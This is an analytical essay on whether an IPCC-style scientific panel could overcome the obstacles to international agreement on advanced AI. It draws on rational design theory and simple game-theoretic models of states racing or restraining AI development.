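# Is scientific disagreement what blocks international agreement on AI? What an IPCC-style panel can and cannot remove

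## The IPCC model and the question it raises for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science of climate change for governments. Since 2018, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have repeatedly proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI), and two international assessments of AI now exist. Most of these proposals rest on the view that states have not agreed on common rules for the most advanced AI systems because their governments do not share an understanding of what the technology can do or how dangerous it is. On this view, cooperation will come more easily once they do.

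Whether scientific disagreement is what blocks an agreement on AI affects where diplomats should put their effort. If it is, a good panel should bring an agreement within reach. But if states would still disagree about who bears the cost or whether a rival will cheat, a panel could do its job perfectly without leading to a treaty.

### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. As an assessment body, it gathers and weighs existing research for governments, but does no research of its own and makes no rules. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Its authors may project the results of different scenarios and discuss the implications of each response, but they do not tell governments which response to choose.

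The IPCC's member governments meet in plenary at least once a year, decide the budget and the scope of each report by consensus, and elect a Bureau of scientists for each assessment cycle. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau picks the authors from among them. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (reducing emissions).

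The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the steps for producing a report. A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and governments decide whether to go ahead with it. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. The authors then write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers, and both experts and governments comment on these. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the replies. The authors use a fixed vocabulary to express how confident they are in each finding.

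At the end of an IPCC assessment, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors until they agree on the wording. The full chapters need only "acceptance", which means that delegates endorse the text without debating each sentence. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that the line-by-line stage is appealing because it makes governments active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its content. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in a later negotiation.

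An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The current cycle, the seventh, began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when its main reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) counted their meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026 as the sixth failure in a row. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reported that in early December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the dates again. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028, in time for the next stocktake of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting, arguing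 that scientific rigour and wide participation need more time. Those reasons are respectable, but the date also determines whether the findings reach negotiators in time for the stocktake, and no finding about the climate can settle what the date should be.

A member can also stop taking part. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to leave the IPCC, one of 66 organisations listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so in practice a government leaves by no longer attending, nominating authors or paying. The United States had been withdrawing in this way since early 2025, when it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal put the US share of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history at around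 30%. Scientists at US institutions still serve as authors, through other channels.

### Proposals to copy it for AI

In June 2018, Canada and France announced the first government-level plan, an International Panel on AI. Canada's Prime Minister described it as a future global point of reference for understanding and sharing research on AI. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported as having fifteen founding members: fourteen states and the European Union. China was not among them. The partnership's stated aim was to connect theory and practice in AI policy, which is quite different from producing a comprehensive assessment that nearly every government has to endorse, as the IPCC does. The Swiss think tank foraus followed the IPCC model more closely. Its *Making Sense of AI* (2019) listed gaps for such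 a body to fill, including the monitoring and forecasting of technical progress and the lack of global participation.

Interest rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four institutions that states might build in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One of these, a Commission on Frontier AI, would convene experts to reach a common scientific position on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. They argued for it on the grounds that experts disagreed widely and that states might have to act before the harms appeared, which is difficult without an accepted account of where the technology is heading.

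Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a consensus. They noted that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI had no comparable body of experts and literature. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature discipline to limit the influence of political interests.

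Three months later, just before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several well-known figures in the industry took up the idea. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the case in the Financial Times in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They argued that governments had to deal with "lawmakers' basic lack of understanding" of AI before regulating it. Within days, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller outline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was one of its seven signatories. The proposed panel would at first only find facts. It would have no regulatory power and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed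 information. In the same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian (as relayed by Slashdot) that the world should "start with something like the IPCC" and build up from there.

Suleyman and Schmidt's industry proposal departs from the IPCC model by calling for computer scientists and researchers, rather than political appointees or diplomats, to staff and lead the panel. Scientists write the IPCC's reports too, but diplomats approve the summaries, which ties governments to the findings. Without this step, a panel would work faster and face less interference, but governments would find its conclusions easier to ignore.

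In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis called shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on issues such as climate change and biodiversity (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). For AI, they recommended several complementary reports with different contributors, because states differ in their priorities and expertise.

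Two such efforts are under way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which began with the Bletchley summit of 2023. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls its 2025 edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and says that 96 experts worked on it, including an advisory panel with members from 30 countries. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), in February 2026. The panel will synthesise existing research in a yearly report, with shorter briefs in between.

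### What it would mean for science to be the binding obstacle

An obstacle to an agreement is binding if removing it, with all else unchanged, would make the agreement possible. Suppose every government had the same estimate of how likely AI systems of a given power are to cause harm and how large that harm would be, while the states' economies, rivalries, voters and means of checking on one another stayed the same. If the governments would then sign an agreement that they refuse today, scientific disagreement was the binding obstacle. If not, something else is holding them back, and a panel cannot remove it by improving the estimate.

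The condition "all else unchanged" rules out a second intervention from outside, such as a new method of verification or a payment to the reluctant party. A government that comes to believe in a serious danger may therefore accept inspections it used to reject, and this change counts in favour of the scientific explanation because it follows from the new estimate.

Two similar claims are weaker. The first is that shared science is necessary, so that states cannot reach an agreement without it. Even if this is true, other obstacles could still block an agreement, so showing that shared science is necessary does not show that it is the only thing missing. The second is that shared science is useful, meaning that it makes an agreement more likely, quicker or better designed, though states might reach one without it or fail to reach one even with it.

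Most of the proposals make only one of these weaker claims, that shared scientific understanding is necessary for agreement or that it is useful. The word "precondition" implies necessity, as does, roughly, Suleyman and Schmidt's insistence that understanding has to come before regulation. Suleyman and colleagues claimed only usefulness when they wrote that their panel "could pave the way for further cooperation", as did Ho and colleagues when they wrote that consensus had the potential to facilitate action. Even necessity may be too strong a claim, since Bommasani, who wants more scientific consensus in AI policy, concedes that governments have sometimes set important policy without consulting scientists at all. Anyone who expects a treaty to follow from a successful panel needs the stronger claim that scientific disagreement is the binding obstacle, and these proposals do not argue for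 it.

Two papers give reasons to doubt that scientific disagreement is what blocks international agreement on AI. In a table matching the functions of international institutions to the goals they might serve, Ho and colleagues marked consensus-building "yes" for spreading beneficial technology and for ensuring safe development and use, but "no" for managing geopolitical risk. For that goal, they marked "yes" for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing hardware. Scholefield and colleagues, reviewing proposals for AI treaties, treat building scientific consensus as one of five processes, alongside standards, auditing, verification and incentives to take part. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they come from people who favour international agreements.

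### Four kinds of disagreement

The thought experiment equalises one thing, what states believe about the danger. States can disagree about at least four.

Some disagreements are about facts. For example, Ho and colleagues say experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. An assessment body is suited to disputes like this because better evidence can, in principle, resolve them.

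They can also disagree about values, meaning how much weight to give outcomes that both sides expect. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said the United States would address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the Paris summit in 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. Bommasani quotes the two speeches side by side. The country's priorities changed with its government, and priorities can differ between countries in the same way. We can't tell from the speeches alone how much of the change was in values, because the two administrations may also have held different beliefs about the danger.

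A third subject is how to divide the benefits and burdens. Many treaty proposals would regulate any AI model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected run from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Part of this range reflects factual uncertainty about which models are dangerous. But two states that agreed on the danger could still disagree about the threshold, because a high one burdens only the countries with the largest projects, while a low one also burdens those trying to catch up.

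Finally, states can disagree about each other's intentions. Ho and colleagues expect that some states would hesitate to join a high-stakes agreement on AI development, comparable to an arms control treaty, for fear that others would secretly break it. Two governments might accept every line of the same scientific report and still suspect each other of planning to continue development in a hidden data centre. The experts on a scientific panel study AI systems and their effects, and have no special knowledge of what a rival government intends.

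### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers three simple models of such situations. In the first two, two states must each choose whether to slow AI development or to race.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: racing while the other slows, both slowing, both racing, and slowing while the other races. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that both slow.

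The assurance game swaps the top two outcomes in that ranking, so each state most prefers that both slow down. Each will slow down if it is confident that the other will, and race otherwise.

In the Battle of the Sexes game, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Similarly, two states may both prefer a common rule on AI to none, but each may want a different rule. They can fail to agree on either one even when they hold identical beliefs about the danger.

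## How rational design theory matches institutions to problems

Each of these games isolates one obstacle, but states negotiating over AI may face several at once. Rational design, a theory in international relations, deals with them together. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states create international institutions deliberately to serve their own goals, and that institutions differ in who may join, what they cover and who holds a veto because their creators faced different problems. On this view, anyone designing an institution for AI should first work out which problems the states have.

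### Problems and design features

A distribution problem is a dispute over which of several possible agreements to choose. Canada and the United States may know how many salmon their fleets will catch off the West Coast and still quarrel over each country's share. An enforcement problem is the incentive to break an agreement even though everyone would be better off if all kept it. Most negotiations involve both problems to varying degrees. If a first strike could paralyse an opponent, for example, the fear of cheating on an arms control agreement would matter far more than the number of weapons each side could keep. Both problems become harder as the number of states grows, particularly if some are much larger or more powerful than others.

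Koremenos and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing what one's own or others' actions will lead to. Several governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, for instance, without knowing how much oil is there. Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what other states want or intend. When India tested nuclear weapons, other governments could not be sure whether it hoped to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China. Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what other states are doing. A state that has given up biological weapons may be unable to find out whether the others have too.

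A remedy for one kind of uncertainty may do nothing for another. Strict conditions for joining an alliance can help its members learn what a newcomer wants, but they won't help anyone understand a new technology.

States can respond to these problems by varying five features of an institution. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the institution covers. Centralization means giving a task to one common body. Control is how members make decisions, including who can block them. Flexibility is how much members can adjust when circumstances change, for example through escape clauses or scheduled renegotiation.

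Collecting information is the least intrusive kind of centralization. The International Monetary Fund, for example, publishes figures on its members' balance of payments so that each member doesn't have to gather the data itself. An assessment body for AI would be similarly mild, and much less intrusive than an agency that could inspect data centres or punish violations.

### What C2 does and does not predict

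Koremenos and colleagues linked the problems to the features in sixteen conjectures, which they based on game theory but did not derive formally. Conjecture C2, that centralization increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, bears most directly on scientific panels.

They give two reasons for it. First, states can share the cost of research, as they do when they coordinate their work in Antarctica. Second, states may all benefit from sharing what they know, even though each has its own reasons to share selectively or dishonestly. A common institution can organise the exchange in ways that make honest reports more likely.

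C2 predicts what uncertain states will build, not whether it will work, so it doesn't show that a panel will bring states closer to an agreement. In *Rational Design* (2001), the concluding article of the same journal issue, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal explain that they deliberately set effectiveness aside. Their theory also assumes that states value their future dealings enough to make cooperation possible. And because they study institutions that states did create, they can say little about negotiations that failed. The two international assessments of AI are roughly what C2 predicts, given how little governments know about the technology, but their existence is not evidence that a treaty will follow.

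Reducing scientific uncertainty may not help. Koremenos and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the state of the world can, under certain conditions, make cooperation easier. They do not elaborate, but one plausible condition is that governments cannot yet tell which of them a rule will favour, and so have less reason to fight over its terms. A precise assessment could then make agreement harder by showing some governments that they would lose. In other cases uncertainty makes a distribution problem worse, and better information should help. Koremenos and colleagues also give some reason to think that shared knowledge helps, observing that the early climate negotiations centred on reaching a common understanding of the problem and that progress on institutions depended closely on reaching it.

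### Remedies for the other problems

Koremenos and colleagues also expect centralization when states are uncertain about behaviour (C1), but here states need information about one another's conduct. They compare this to a system in which traders check a central record of how others have behaved before doing business with them. Where the temptation to cheat is strong, they expect states to go further and let a third party judge disputes or enforce the rules (C4). Such a body can be useful even without the power to coerce. They noted in 2001 that the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not enforce its rulings, but that states usually obeyed them, partly because a public finding against a state damages its reputation.

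When states are unsure of each other's preferences, rational design theory predicts that they will restrict membership (M2). Meeting a demanding entry requirement is a costly signal, meaning an action that only a state with genuine intentions would find worthwhile. NATO, for example, expects applicants to meet political conditions and modernise their armed forces. If joining is easy, a state's decision to join reveals little. Joining the IPCC commits a government to almost nothing, which helps explain why nearly every country belongs and why membership is a poor guide to a government's climate policy.

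The theory has two main remedies for distribution problems. Wider membership (M3) lets a state that does badly compared with one partner do well compared with another. Wider scope (S2) lets states trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

The table shows how well the case studies accompanying the 2001 article supported these conjectures, and whether an IPCC-style panel would provide the remedy.

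| Problem | Predicted response | Results in the 2001 case studies | Does an assessment body supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | C2: more centralization | Two positive, one qualified negative | Yes, by pooling research |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | C1: more centralization | Two positive, one qualified negative | No, it does not monitor states |
| Enforcement | C4: more centralization | Three positive (one weakly), one negative | No, it cannot judge or punish violations |
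| Uncertainty about preferences | M2: restricted membership | Two positive | No, joining costs too little to reveal intentions |
| Distribution | M3: wider membership | Three positive (one weakly) | In part, since it can include many states but gives them nothing to trade |
| Distribution | S2: wider scope | One positive, one qualified negative | No, it can study many issues but cannot link concessions |

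The remedies can also conflict, because no membership rule can be both restrictive and open. States that distrust each other's intentions have reason to keep an AI agreement small and demanding, while those worried about their share of the benefits have reason to open it to more members.

A central body is only one possible response, even to scientific uncertainty. States can keep a veto over decisions that might turn out badly for them (conjecture V3). The IPCC's line-by-line approval adds this kind of control to pooled research. States can also write agreements that are easy to revise (F1). For example, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty could change it only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years, and they met regularly to learn how it was working. After that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

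The option of a flexible agreement weakens the case that scientific disagreement is what blocks a treaty. Governments that disagree about the dangers of AI could still sign an agreement whose thresholds they would revisit every two years, if they could settle their other differences. Scientific uncertainty would then affect the form of the treaty without preventing it.

### Where AI falls

Issues differ in their mix of uncertainties. Koremenos and colleagues describe environmental policy as an area of enormous uncertainty about the state of the world, most of it scientific, and much less uncertainty about preferences. Roughly the reverse was true in the last years of the Cold War, when the superpowers knew a good deal about each other's forces but each was unsure what the other wanted.

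AI seems to combine both kinds of uncertainty. Experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is, as they once did about many environmental threats. Governments also have reason to wonder whether a rival wants safety or supremacy, as the superpowers did. AI may be harder than the late Cold War in one respect. A rival's training runs are harder to count than missile silos were, which adds uncertainty about behaviour.

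If AI belongs here, even a completely successful panel would leave states still unsure of their rivals, much as they were in the late Cold War. States can reach agreement under those conditions, as the superpowers did when they signed major arms control treaties. But neither superpower doubted what nuclear weapons could do, so they did not need better science about the danger. An issue can also start with all three kinds of uncertainty and lose only the scientific kind, as in the transatlantic dispute over hormone-treated beef.

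### When states have reasons to mislead

The second argument for C2, that a common body can encourage honest reporting, depends on how much the states' interests conflict. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, analysed a model in which two players want to choose the same option but have limited information about which game they are playing. Both may do better with option A, both may do better with option B, or they may prefer different options, as in the Battle of the Sexes. Each player has some private evidence about which game it is and can send the other a non-binding message that doesn't itself change either player's payoff, which game theorists call cheap talk.

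In a simplified version of the problem, the three situations are equally likely and only one player, X, knows which is real. In the Battle of the Sexes, X prefers A. If the other player, Y, is inclined to believe X, X will recommend A as best for both when that is true and also in the Battle of the Sexes, when it is false. Half of X's recommendations of A will therefore be dishonest. Y may still follow them, because agreeing on A is better than failing to agree, but Y can't tell whether A is best for both. Y can fully trust X only when X recommends B, since X never gains from recommending B falsely.

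Morrow concluded that problems of distribution and information interfere with each other, and that an arrangement for cooperation can solve either one but not both. For example, the players can avoid a fight over distribution by letting one of them lead, but the follower then has a motive to withhold information that the leader could use to exploit it.

This is a serious problem for an AI panel that relies on what governments and companies choose to disclose. The intellectual property protection that Suleyman and colleagues proposed would reduce the fear of leaks, but a company or government could still disclose only the evidence that favours the rules it wants. A panel can partly avoid this problem by using only published research, which outsiders can check, but it then misses whatever developers have kept to themselves.

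*International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* describes a similar problem in a formal model, where states delegate policy choices to an international organisation only if their aims are close enough and they have little uncertainty about each other's preferences. Delegation improves coordination, but states also put more resources into signalling, because each misrepresents its preferences to move the common policy towards what it wants. The result suggests that trust is more likely to lead to strong common institutions than to result from them. It does not count against panels, because commissioning a report is a much smaller step than delegating a policy choice.

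### Tests and objections

Eight studies in the same 2001 issue applied the theory to subjects ranging from trade and river pollution to prisoners of war. Koremenos and colleagues counted nearly 70% of the studies' findings as strongly positive and about 11% as strongly negative. Predictions about the three kinds of uncertainty did especially well, with 13 confirmations in 14 tests.

Only three of the studies addressed C2. Walter Mattli's study, one of those that supported it, examined how companies settle international business disputes through private arbitration. The companies often came from different regions and spoke different languages, and established arbitration procedures made it clearer which rules applied. John Richards's study of aviation after the Second World War gave a qualified negative result. States were very uncertain about the future of the market, but they dealt with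 this mainly by keeping control themselves, including by requiring that they set major fares unanimously. Neither study was about a scientific dispute, and Mattli's was about companies rather than states, so they are weak evidence for what governments will do when they disagree about the dangers of a technology.

Koremenos later assembled much broader evidence. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) introduced a project that takes a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and codes each one for the cooperation problems behind it. One analysis in Koremenos's 2016 book of the same name relates the number of participants to the chance that they create a new body or delegate to an existing one. Another looks at how enforcement problems affect the use of escape clauses, depending on uncertainty about the state of the world. These analyses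 concern the conjectures about numbers and flexibility, not C2. The average agreement in the sample does not set up an intergovernmental body, which fits the warning in the 2001 article that states are wary of centralization.

Alexander Wendt, whom the editors invited to comment on the project, raised a more basic objection in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*. He argued that the theory ignores rival explanations of institutional design and deeper causes that might lie behind the ones it identifies. He also thought that explaining past choices would only partly help people making new ones, who need to know whether an institution works and which values it should serve. Koremenos and colleagues agreed that both questions needed more study, but replied that past cases are the only ones available to test a theory.

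Koremenos and colleagues also accepted Wendt's point that they had treated uncertainty as risk, assuming that states know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. This matters for AI because some bad outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of, and a panel cannot put a probability on those. They suggested that centralization, control and flexibility would probably still be useful when outcomes are unknown, because these features help institutions adapt to surprises.

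Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, accepted the rationalist approach but criticised how the project had carried it out. Nine of the sixteen conjectures appeared in two or fewer of the case studies. Five of the eight studies dealt with economic issues and only one with the environment. Duffield also objected that the theory gives no guidance on measuring uncertainty. Researchers can find some uncertainty in any international issue, so they cannot show that uncertainty explains anything unless they can tell a high level from a low one. Koremenos's random sample and coding rules answer the complaint about case selection and partly answer the one about measurement.

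Duffield also criticized centralization as too broad a category. It covers everything from collecting statistics to enforcing rules, regardless of whether all the members, a few of them or independent officials do the work. Koremenos and colleagues had already admitted that the concept needed refining. This breadth matters here because a finding that states centralize in response to uncertainty could refer to a scientific panel, an arbitration centre or an inspectorate.

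Duffield disagreed more sharply with Koremenos and colleagues about power. They had left it out as a separate cause, arguing that there was no clear reason to expect it to vary with the cooperation problems. Duffield replied that power affects how much states worry about relative gains and how much they lose when a partner cheats. On AI, Duffield seems to be right. A state with a large lead can survive a rival's cheating more easily than one that is barely ahead, so the balance of power helps determine how severe the enforcement problem is.

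Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, noted that most scholars testing the theory had shown that a problem was present and that the institution had the predicted feature, but had not checked whether negotiators chose the feature because of the problem. Thompson therefore followed the climate negotiations over time. Uncertainty explained the flexibility of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions, fairly well. Later changes made the regime even more flexible, but these came from bargaining power and states' efforts to secure better terms for themselves, not from the uncertainty that remained. Anyone who explains the AI panels by scientific uncertainty would likewise need evidence of why governments agreed to them.

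### Experts who change what states want

Duffield also faulted the theory for neglecting ideas, including the beliefs about cause and effect that a scientific panel addresses. Such beliefs were central to the political scientist Peter Haas's earlier work on epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share an understanding of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, values and a policy aim.

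Haas's best-known case was the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal countries adopted in 1975 to control pollution. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), he argued that the plan strengthened a group of ecologists and marine scientists, who then steered their governments towards new objectives. National policies converged, and the experts successfully pressed for stronger and broader rules.

Rational design can account for part of this. In the theory, a state's underlying preferences stay the same while its beliefs change. A government that learns that sewage is ruining its own beaches has the same goals as before, but a better idea of how to achieve them. But Haas argues that the experts also changed who had influence within the government, and so which goals it pursued. Koremenos and colleagues accept that preferences can shift when new actors become involved, and that rational choice may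 not fully explain how states come to share an understanding of a problem.

If Haas's account applies to AI, a panel could do more than the table suggests. Officials who came to see uncontrolled AI development as a threat to their own country might care less about which state gained most from a rule, which would shrink the distribution problem without compensation. But the Mediterranean scientists broadly agreed and had access to people in power, and Ho and colleagues doubted that AI had a comparable body of experts. The Mediterranean scientists also promoted a policy, which is not allowed in IPCC reports, so an AI panel that copied the IPCC's neutrality would give up part of what made those scientists influential.

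## What changes when every state accepts the same risk estimate

A panel as neutral on policy as the IPCC can still try to give governments a shared risk estimate, meaning a probability and size of harm that they all accept. An example with made-up numbers shows when such an estimate would change what two states do.

### Two states and one estimate

Each state either restrains its AI development or races. If both restrain, each gets 0. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 10 (*A*), and its rival loses 10. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which each state loses 100 (*L*) no matter who caused it. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do.

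A state that races alone therefore expects 10 − 100*q*, while the state left behind expects −10 − 100*q*. If both race, each expects −100*p*.

If a state expects its rival to show restraint, its payoff is 0 from restraint and 10 − 100*q* from racing, so it will show restraint only if *q* is at least 0.10, which is *A* divided by *L*. If it expects its rival to race, its payoff is −10 − 100*q* from restraint and −100*p* from racing, so it will race unless joining in would raise the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.10. The table gives the payoffs for three estimates that both states accept. Mutual restraint has a payoff of 0 in every row.

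| Shared estimate | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both racing | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.05, *p* = 0.10 | +5 | −15 | −10 | Race, whatever the other does |
| *q* = 0.20, *p* = 0.25 | −10 | −30 | −25 | Do what the other does |
| *q* = 0.20, *p* = 0.35 | −10 | −30 | −35 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

At the lowest risk estimate, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each ends up with −10, although both would prefer 0 and they agree on every figure. Neither could rely on the other's promise of restraint without some way to punish a state that broke it.

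At *q* = 0.20 and *p* = 0.25, the two states are in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on trust. Let *x* be the probability that the other state will restrain. Restraining then pays −30(1 − *x*) on average, and racing pays −10*x* − 25(1 − *x*). Restraining is at least as good when 10*x* ≥ 5(1 − *x*), so a state will restrain only if it thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that the other will too.

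A higher shared risk estimate reduces how much the states need to trust each other. Suppose a second racer always adds 0.05 to the risk. At *q* = 0.12, each state would have to be about 71% sure that the other won't race. At *q* = 0.50, 11% would be enough. If a second racer added 0.10 or more, as in the last row of the table, the states would need no trust.

Now suppose the states disagree. One believes the lowest estimate in the table and the other believes *q* = 0.20 and *p* = 0.25. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would hold back if it thought the optimist was likely enough to do the same, but it races too if it knows what the optimist believes. If a panel convinced the optimist of the higher figures, the two states could, with enough trust, keep an agreement that was impossible before. Scientific disagreement would then have been what blocked agreement. But the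 evidence might support the optimist. If the panel established the lower figures, the pessimist would give up any restraint, and both states would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A much richer model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) produces a similar pattern. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, from a complete stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is.

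Both firms in the model know the risk, so if either races, it is not because they disagree about the science. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches the related result that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

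### A larger prize

The assurance game changes if one state gains 30 instead of 10 from racing alone, with *q* at 0.20 and *p* at 0.25. That state now expects +10 from racing if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it expects −25 from racing and −30 from falling behind, so it races in either case. The rival can work this out and races too, although its own stakes have not changed. Both states accept the panel's estimate in full, and both expect to lose 25. The panel would have to establish a risk of at least 0.30 to make the state with more to gain hold back.

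The same thing happens if a government counts the catastrophe as less costly than its rival does. The result depends on the ratio of *A* to *L*, and a panel that estimates only the probability of an accident does not settle either value.

Some of the disagreement about *A* is factual. Advocates of racing often assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is less likely than they suggest, even if AI progress suddenly accelerates, and that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once states lower their expected gains. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) An assessment body could examine how quickly rivals copy a breakthrough, or how long a lead lasts.

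Other parts of *A*, the winner's advantage, are harder to assess. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varies the winner's advantage from nothing to winner-takes-all. That advantage depends partly on how hostile the countries are and how quickly a technical victory would become a military one. A country that expects its rival to use a lead against it has good reason to value winning highly, and a report on the safety of AI systems would not change that.

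### Two deals to choose from

Suppose the states can now choose between two deals, instead of having only one way to restrain. One deal gives the first state a payoff of +4 and the second state −4, and the other reverses these payoffs. Similarly, a high limit on computing power would favour some countries and a low limit would favour others.

At *p* = 0.25, both states do far better under either deal than by racing, which leaves each with −25. Either deal would also last, because at *q* = 0.20 even the state that gets −4 would get −10 if it broke the deal and raced alone. But each state gets 8 more from the deal it prefers than from the other, and the risk estimate doesn't help them choose. If the panel raised its estimate, failing to agree would be worse for both states, which might speed up the negotiations. A higher estimate would also let a stubborn state press its rival to accept an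 even worse deal.

At *p* = 0.02, each state expects to lose only 2 from racing, so the one offered −4 prefers no deal. The break-even point is *p* = 0.04. Raising a lower estimate above that point could make both deals acceptable. The states would then agree that some deal is better than none, but they would still have a distribution problem.

### When it helps not to know who will lose

In rational design theory, uncertainty can sometimes make cooperation easier. Suppose that in our example *p* is still 0.02, but an outside body can enforce a treaty. The only draft will give one state +4 and the other −4, and nobody knows which state will gain. Each state thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0 from signing and −2 from racing, and both sign. If a panel identifies the loser before they sign, that state will refuse unless the winner pays it at least 2.

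In *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, Kolstad measures how hard it is to reach a voluntary agreement by the side payments needed to make a treaty an improvement for every state. In Kolstad's model, agreement is easier when states are uncertain about costs and benefits, a condition economists call the veil of uncertainty. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, trace the result to a 1998 paper by Na and Shin and note that later papers reached the same negative conclusion about reducing uncertainty through learning.

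The effect depends on what states are uncertain about. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) separates systematic uncertainty, about the model of costs and benefits itself, from distributional uncertainty, about how those costs and benefits fall on different states. Only distributional uncertainty protects the draft treaty above. If both states had underestimated the danger, learning the truth would have made them more willing to sign. A panel's estimate of the total risk from AI would leave the distributional uncertainty, and therefore the protection, in place.

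This problem is smaller if governments already know who leads in AI, because they can already guess who would lose from a limit, and learning removes little uncertainty. The winner can also compensate the loser. In the example, the winner gains 6 from the treaty compared with racing, so it could give the loser 2 and still be 4 better off. Learning does lasting damage only where states cannot or will not compensate each other.

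### What rivals learn about each other

Information about a rival's progress has different effects from information about the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at the maximum enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

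In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 2 face a disaster risk of 0 if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. When capabilities are public, a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead.

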